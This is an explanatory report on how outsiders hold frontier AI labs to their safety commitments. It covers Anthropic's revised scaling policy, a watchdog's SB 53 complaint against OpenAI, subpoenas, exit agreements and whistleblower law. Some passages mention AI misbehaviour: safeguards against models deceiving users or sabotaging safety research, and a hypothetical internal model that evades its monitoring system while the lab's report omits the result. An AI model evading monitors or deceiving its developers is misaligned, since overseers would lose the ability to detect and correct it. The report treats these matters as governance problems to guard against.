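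OpenAI had probably begun writing the system card before his last complaint, since a company can hardly produce one from nothing in five days. His earlier complaints could have mattered, but other people were also pressing the company. Senators had sent it questions about safety that summer, and a news report had described its GPT-4o tests as rushed. OpenAI may also have intended to publish all along and been late. An employee's account of why the card came out when it did would be much better evidence of his influence than the timing, as would a long record of cases in which OpenAI fixed the omissions that critics noticed and left the others alone.

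A close reading of a company's promises sometimes favors the company. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power, spread over four years, for work on aligning superintelligence by any team. Many people had believed that the promise was to the superalignment team. Taken literally, it didn't oblige OpenAI to provide any of the computing power before 2027. He still thought the company had violated the spirit of the promise by refusing the superalignment team's requests and giving it no plan.

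He also caught OpenAI misdescribing its own framework. The company announced that it wouldn't release a model that crossed the "medium" risk threshold without sufficient safeguards, but the framework set that condition at "high". He assumed this was an honest mistake. Another reader interpreted the wording differently, and they argued about which zone lay above which threshold. If two people who study these documents can't agree on what a threshold means, a company accused of crossing it can use the ambiguity as an excuse.

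### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would put certain safeguards in place, or pause if it couldn't. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

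In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the new policy with the old one. Both write for GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses | No pledge to pause |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment at a later capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
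| Future safeguards | Start high, and perhaps lower them if rivals don't match | Start lower, and raise them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Adds a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which don't bind the company |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a serious effort to match any rival that had better ones, if it could do so at a similar cost.

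Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting together, but the tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed one. Government action had been slow. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. The strictest security standard proposed by RAND, a research organisation, is meant to stop the most capable spies, and RAND thinks no one can currently meet it. Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's arguments, that a threshold that triggers a ruinous pause gives a company a reason to deny having reached it.

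Karnofsky (2026), who led work on the new version, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

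Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he thanked the company for admitting this before it reached the thresholds, since silence would have been worse. He also reported that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka, who had exposed the company's concealed severance terms, called the old policy unworkable and thought it was right to abandon it. Both wanted Anthropic to face consequences for having made the promise, so that its next one would be credible.

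Their best evidence is a public exchange from before the change. A sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read it. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka added that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Readers can look up Hubinger's comment but have only Habryka's account of the conversations.

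The old escape clause is a weaker excuse than Karnofsky suggests. In version 2, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as meaning that Anthropic is now willing to reach the threshold first. Someone who read the old clause in 2024 could have predicted that Anthropic would give up the pledge under competitive pressure, but not that it would do so before any rival had triggered the clause.

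Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding, so they preferred that it drop the pledge openly. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought little was lost with the pledge. They worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the new reports, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". They suggested easy promises it could have made anyway, such as a minimum staff for its safety goals.

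Mowshowitz and the GovAI writers agree about most of what changed, but they disagree about how much a company should be penalized for breaking a promise if it is honest about doing so. No document can settle that disagreement, though a later event could bear on it. Mowshowitz has committed to saying publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period despite serious harm to its own interests.

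The objections had at most a small effect on the text. On 2 April Anthropic issued version 3.1, which it says responded to readers who had noticed unclear language. The new version defined more precisely how much AI would have to speed up AI progress to cross the research threshold, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic says neither edit significantly changed the policy, and the second does not commit it to pausing. Mowshowitz's post had appeared only the day before, so it is very unlikely to have prompted the edits.

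Version 3.2, from the end of April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had complained the month before that independent review applied only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, and its Risk Reports were new enough that it might have wanted to adjust the procedure anyway. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the retreat, but none of the revisions Anthropic described up to May restored the pledge.

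### The Midas Project tests a law

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, specialises in checking whether AI companies keep their commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies with limits on dangerous AI. When the deadline arrived in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. That standard is strict, because a company with a decent policy that lacked one element would fail, as would a company that had published nothing. The group also logs changes to companies' policies on a page called Watchtower.

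Until 2026, a critic who caught a company breaking its safety framework could only embarrass it. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and not mislead anyone about whether they comply. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, so a critic who finds a violation could now, in principle, prompt a case worth millions of dollars.

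Within weeks, Johnston's group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach "high" risk in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

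OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Citing its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, the company said the model had not shown such autonomy.

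Two disputes are mixed together here. The first is about wording, which outsiders can argue on equal terms. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model, not in the report that came with it. Outsiders are at a disadvantage in the second dispute, which is about the model itself. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project could point out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, but it couldn't run the company's tests or question its experts.

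The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of February, no official finding on the allegation was public. California sued OpenAI that November, but by then the state had much more serious incidents from that summer to complain about, so the lawsuit by itself doesn't vindicate the Midas Project.

The law may also lead companies to promise less. Johnston himself remarked that SB 53 requires very little of companies, since they write their own plans and can change them as long as they are honest about it. After OpenAI's argument over a single phrase, lawyers would probably advise other companies to write vaguer plans. Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so critics can't accuse it of breaking the law simply by quoting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law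 also doesn't cover some of the most alarming conduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack anyway, and has since asked California to strengthen the law.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics outside the labs owe them no confidentiality, but a lab can still use a subpoena to demand evidence from them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, which had both been involved in the campaign over SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company wanted private communications about the bill and information about the groups' contacts and funders, especially Elon Musk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the demand to his group covered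 all its communications with journalists, among others. The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation.

OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said the subpoenas were part of the company's existing court fight with Musk. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin, that sheriffs normally deliver subpoenas, and that the company hadn't opposed SB 53 but had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. The Next Web, however, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once fought.

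Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, since a company in litigation may fairly ask who funds a critic who has joined the other side. It is less clear why a dispute with Musk would require a small watchdog's messages to reporters. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand is expensive for a nonprofit, which has to pay a lawyer and search its records, and costs a large company very little. A lab employee might also hesitate to write to a watchdog if she knows that her employer could one day ask a court for the message.

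The subpoena didn't silence the Midas Project, which made its SB 53 allegation a few months later. But it gave Johnston and Calvin a personal reason to resent OpenAI, which a cautious reader would consider when judging their criticism.

### What employees can say in public

In 2024 Stein-Perlman published a list of requests to Anthropic, which he considered the best frontier lab on safety and the most likely to listen to him. One was that it encourage its staff to discuss their views with outsiders, provided that they kept its secrets and made clear that they weren't speaking for the company. (Within three days he had decided that publishing the list was a poor use of everybody's attention.)

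Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, replied that he already felt free to do this, and did so with friends, at public events and sometimes online. He wrote that avoiding misleading statements while keeping confidences took far more effort than people imagine. He routinely showed his public comments to several colleagues before posting them, and often redrafted them after that review. Another commenter, who works in policy, compared it to holding a long conversation about AI risk without using or even hinting at anything you had learned from one particular website, so that every claim would need a separate public source.

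An outside critic also has to rely on public sources, but she can publish the same afternoon and needn't worry about what her phrasing gives away. Hatfield-Dodds's colleagues presumably catch mistakes as well as secrets, so the delay has some benefit. But reviewers who all work for the company being discussed are likely to question criticism more closely than praise. Even if they never do, the effort of having comments checked means that well-meaning insiders will write less. A third commenter sympathised but thought that Anthropic, as an institution, still owed the public a much clearer picture of what it would do if a test showed something frightening.

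Many safety researchers at the labs privately think the race to build advanced AI is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask them to say so publicly. One commenter on the post did, calling the present way of developing AI "completely insane". Another disagreed that pushing for a ban was the best plan.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Nate Soares of MIRI had the most useful argument there. Nanda doubted that statements from a handful of safety researchers would add much to the warnings Hinton had already given. He expected fewer than 50 lab employees to sign a demand that everyone, including their own company, be made to stop. He thought an internal memo would do more good, with less risk that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about everything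 else.

Soares worried that listeners who hear a cheerful lab researcher on a podcast may assume the scientists have things under control, when the researcher actually thinks the whole situation is mad. He guessed that even 12 respected people speaking plainly at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say, and he pointed out that at least one Anthropic employee had apparently spoken that way and kept his job.

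Nanda thought that a researcher who kept making such remarks in interviews would lose permission to give them, but probably not her job. Company press offices often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts want to be able to invite the lab's staff again. He therefore advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind, and he regretted that people might draw the wrong conclusions from his own recent appearance. Soares replied that if a lab would let him discuss his research only if he hid his opinion of the race, he would rather leave and say why.

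A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind sided with Soares. He recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, often without anything specific to fear. For some time he had hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, but he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. Staff could stay cautious even if a lab relaxed all its rules to encourage open discussion.

"Pacing the Frontier" later drew over a thousand signatures, but it didn't include a call for anyone to stop, so it doesn't refute Nanda's estimate. Nobody has yet tested that estimate with the blunter statement he had in mind.

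### What the documents leave out

If a lab ran ten tests of a model and reported only the six reassuring ones, its report could look the same as if it had run only those six. Stein-Perlman can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the published results, but he can't find unpublished ones. Anthropic plans to cut text from its Risk Reports where needed to comply with the law or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or privacy. These can be good reasons, but under version 3.0 an outside reviewer has to examine the cuts only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic itself judges that it has cut a significant amount.

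Models that a lab uses only internally are even harder to follow. Anthropic's Risk Reports are an improvement, and Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions about such models in a structured way. But the reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic has decided that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and critics can't dispute that decision about a model they have never heard of.

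Published documents also leave out disagreement within the labs. OpenAI cited the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group when it defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but its statement would have read the same whether the group agreed at once or one member argued for a week that the model was too autonomous. Outsiders usually learn of such arguments only when somebody resigns or talks. At Anthropic, ordinary staff can read the unredacted Risk Reports and can report suspected breaches of the policy internally and anonymously. They are the most likely to notice that a redaction has misled the public, but they owe the company confidentiality.

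## What outsiders can do for whistleblowers

Suppose the researcher with two job offers joined the lab. Two years later she helps test a model that the lab uses only internally, and in some runs the model evades its monitoring system. The lab's next public risk report leaves this out. Her manager says other safeguards make up for the weakness, and she can't tell whether he is right.

She could ask the company's lawyers what she may say and to whom. They may answer honestly, but they represent the company and would help defend it if she later accused it of punishing her. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, whose writer reports a threat from the leader of a frontier lab, warns that a lab which accuses you of breaking the law is "the opposing party". The writer also had trouble hiring a lawyer. Large firms kept declining, apparently because an executive from the lab had already consulted each of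 them and shared enough to create a conflict of interest. Readers can't check this, since the account is anonymous and doesn't name the lab.

People who help whistleblowers need independence from the labs for much the same reason. An adviser who hopes to work at the lab one day has a motive to recommend silence, and an employee who suspects this may never ask for advice.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

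When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing could have cost him the company equity he had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, estimates that this equity was worth about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo first explained his decision on LessWrong, an online forum. In May Kelsey Piper's reporting turned the terms into a national controversy. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. It also said it was releasing former staff from their promises, except those it had promised not to criticise in return. AIWI cites a forum post claiming that the terms had bound more than 500 people, and says that only five releases are publicly confirmed. The rest may also be free to speak, because former staff don't have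 to announce that they were released. But a journalist who gets no answer from a former employee can't easily tell whether the old agreement is the reason.

Press coverage achieved this when the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. It helped that anyone can understand a contract that takes away a person's shares for criticising a company, and that publishing the contract revealed nothing about OpenAI's models. A worrying test result is harder to explain, and a lab has a better reason to keep it secret.

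OpenAI's promise didn't change the law either. Any lab could still propose similar terms, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could keep her quiet anyway.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked the labs for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. Neel Nanda signed while working at Google DeepMind and kept his job, though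 he signed alongside a dozen others and the letter mostly asked for better procedures.

### From a question to a lawyer

The researcher in the example can start by sending an anonymous question to AIWI's Third Opinion service, which uses an encrypted tool and asks insiders to leave out anything confidential. She might ask how often a monitor of this general kind should be expected to miss a model's misbehaviour, and what miss rate would alarm someone who builds such monitors. She and AIWI choose independent experts who could answer. AIWI puts the question to them in confidence and passes on their replies, and she doesn't have to take it any further.

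If the experts tell her that such failures are routine and that her manager's explanation makes sense, it may be best for her to stop there. She has avoided a false alarm that could have lost her the job and made the next warning easier to dismiss. But a question that leaves out confidential details may also leave out whatever makes her case serious. The experts may reply that the answer depends on the lab's other safeguards, which is roughly what her manager said.

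She needs her own lawyer before she tells anyone more. A lawyer can read what she signed and tell her which disclosures the law protects. AIWI would direct her to organisations that specialise in whistleblowing and whose advice is legally privileged, so a court generally can't force them to reveal what she told them. Where the law allows, AIWI also introduces the experts to the lawyers, who may know employment law well but little about AI. AIWI thinks most insiders ask for this help far too late. By then they may have complained in a way that gives them no protection.

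She may also need money. AIWI lists lawyers who take such cases for free and offers grants for legal defence. The anonymous writer was living on savings and found that bodyguards cost thousands of dollars a day, though few whistleblowers will need them. The writer also co-founded More Light, a nonprofit meant to connect people who challenge the labs with lawyers, security specialists and therapists. Older groups, such as The Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project, help whistleblowers from many industries.

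### The company's own channel

Whistleblowers usually complain to their employer first. All six people whose cases AIWI has documented by name did so. If the lab has a good internal channel, the researcher might get the missing result into the next report without risking anything.

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 30 organisations and scholars called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the six companies AIWI examined, only OpenAI had done so, and only after the row over exit agreements. AIWI's *AI Companies* named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral among those that had not. Keeping a policy secret can do harm even if the policy is good, because an employee may not want anyone to notice her asking for it. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to enquire.

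AIWI also asked companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to those reports, and how many people complain of retaliation. These figures would be better evidence of how a company treats whistleblowers than its policy, since any company can promise not to retaliate.

According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's original policy, from October 2024, was general and lacked detail about protections. Complaints went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) want an anonymous channel independent of executives and lawyers, preferably under the board, with monthly updates for the person who complained.

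Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed this but wanted to know whether the company would also publish figures on how staff used the channel, which OpenAI hadn't promised to do. OpenAI later revised its policy, which The Information described as one-upping Anthropic's. The campaign probably deserves some credit. But California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, was also about to require an anonymous internal channel, so both companies had to work on their procedures anyway.

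One company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch wouldn't name it because he was still trying to work with it privately. Working privately may get the company's staff a better policy, but they would surely like to know that their employer had threatened the people they might ask for help. A support group that also advises companies gives up some independence, even if it takes nothing from them.

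### Regulator, press or public

If internal reporting fails, a whistleblower's choice of where to go next depends heavily on the law. The table shows the legal position in November 2026.

| | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial public danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
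| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Current and former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or the authorities | Combined since 2 August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws that could expose AI technology to theft, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | A bill, not yet law |

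The researcher tests models for danger, so SB 53 probably covers her. Reporting the danger itself could be difficult, because a catastrophic risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through one of several listed causes. A model evading its developer's control is one of those causes, but she would still need reasonable grounds to connect a faulty monitor to a disaster on that scale. It may be easier to report that the lab misled the public by leaving out the result, since that could violate the act whether or not the model poses a catastrophic risk.

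SB 53 itself would not protect a salesperson who saw the same test results. California's older whistleblower law covers employees generally, but only if they report lawbreaking. SB 53 probably makes that law more useful, because a large developer that violates its own safety framework now breaks the law.

If the lab then demotes the researcher, she must first show under SB 53 that a violation is more likely than not, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The company must then prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for the demotion. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

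European law shifts the burden of proof further onto the company, which must prove that a dismissal or pay cut had nothing to do with the report, according to *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, a German trade article. An independent researcher with no working relationship to the company can still report a breach but doesn't automatically get these employment protections. Nobody gets protection for hacking into a system to collect evidence.

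The US bill would help people who can't point to a broken law or a likely catastrophe. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face hack and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. The bill's standard of "substantial and specific danger" is familiar because federal employees have had protection for such warnings for decades. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. Bullock and Arnold note that no contract could waive these rights.

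Bullock and Arnold also expect the bill to exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. A pessimist may be alarmed mainly because she thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but that is unlikely to count as a specific danger, so she would be safer reporting the monitor.

The bill has stalled. In June 2026 its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and a Democratic colleague offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In July the Senate failed to agree to start debating the defence bill, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September, but on 5 November Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending.

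Congress could also weaken what the states have done. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that Senate negotiators were discussing a measure to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. If such a bill passed, a lab employee in California might lose the simplest thing she can now report, which is that her lab broke its published plan.

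On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general asked workers to report dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes complaints through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. New York's general whistleblower law also protects workers who report dangers to public health and safety. But Ganz and Koch warn that protection needs an agency with the technical expertise to understand reports and the ability to act on them. An official who can't tell a serious monitoring failure from a routine one may do nothing with a whistleblower's report.

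The press can act faster and attract more attention, but the researcher would give up most of her legal protection by going to it. Ganz and Koch say that American law has no precedent for protecting disclosures made directly to the public, even about a grave and urgent danger, though international good practice protects them. The federal bill wouldn't cover disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. Even if a journalist keeps the researcher's name out of the story, her employer may work out who had the information. In February 2026, an insider disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with company records and identify which employees had seen the leaked information.

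A watchdog that wants to help a whistleblower should usually refuse her documents at first and send her to a lawyer. The documents might make an excellent report, but if the watchdog accepts them, she could lose protection she would have kept by submitting them through a regulator's portal. A lab might also subpoena the watchdog's messages, as OpenAI did to the Midas Project.

### Life afterwards

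In all six cases AIWI names, the company changed something. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook shaped internet safety laws in Britain and the EU. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and his campaign helped get the project cancelled. Shane Jones warned that a Microsoft tool produced violent and sexualised images. Microsoft later added some safety features to the tool, and Jones still works there.

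Other whistleblowers fared worse. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he remains unemployed. Three of the six later founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, but that career is open mainly to people who are already well known.

These cases are a poor guide to what a new whistleblower can expect. AIWI reviewed more than 70 and published 22, all from public sources, and whistleblowers who were ignored rarely leave much of a public record. Only Kokotajlo's named case comes from one of today's leading labs. AIWI also didn't ask the companies for their side. It admits that nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's refusal led to SB 53, but says elsewhere in the same article that his case influenced the law.

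The other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from the published results alone.

An employee may also lose her job without being able to prove why. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation. Other employees who believe her may keep quiet, whether or not they are right.

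The financial loss can be severe. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer who lost her job could miss out on roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. Courts may award her some of that equity, but existing statutes don't explicitly provide for this. A foreign employee could also lose her visa and have to fight the case from abroad. A grant for legal fees covers little of these losses.

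### Joining a lab in order to warn

Some people give whistleblowing as a reason to take a lab job, since a lab might one day hide something terrible and somebody worried should be there to report it. Rogero sympathizes but doubts the plan will work. He expects labs to reserve their most important information for senior staff and to restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some employees already say in private that they would blow the whistle, and he thinks a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do.

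Junior staff do see some important evidence. OpenAI gave departing employees of every rank its exit terms, and the people who run a safety test usually see the result before executives do. The employees Rogero has in mind may also leave or lose their jobs. His doubt is more serious for the future, because a lab that fears leaks can quickly restrict who sees test results.

He also thinks a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the law stops the lab from firing her, her managers can move her away from sensitive work, so she may save her warning for something bigger and wait too long. Anonymous advice partly helps with this problem, because she can put several questions to outside experts before she goes public or reports the lab, and they may tell her that her evidence is already enough.

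Rogero's last doubt, that outsiders may not recognise the evidence, is the hardest to answer. The danger is already obvious to him, so he can't say what legislators would accept as conclusive evidence. Ganz and Koch report that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. But somebody who reports fraud can usually point to a false account and a law against it. SB 53 gives lab employees something similar when a company breaks its published framework, but it helps much less if the company follows an inadequate one.

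These replies give people already inside a lab good reasons to prepare for whistleblowing. They don't make it a good main reason to join, because a newcomer might work on the lab's projects for years and never see anything decisive.

Even excellent legal help won't produce a warning if every employee who would have recognised the danger has left the lab. If some remain, outside support may make up for the departures. Suppose ten employees see the same danger, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 65 percent. If five of them leave first, it falls to 41 percent. A support group that doubled each remaining employee's chance to 20 percent would raise it to 67 percent. In practice, colleagues don't decide independently, since one dismissal can frighten all of them.

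Other outside work also depends on lab employees. Wiblin argues that public criticism of the labs has achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing them. A pessimist who supports whistleblowers therefore relies on other people having taken the kind of job she turned down. She can still advise new applicants to stay away, but it is harder for her to accept Rogero's further advice that people already working at a lab should leave.
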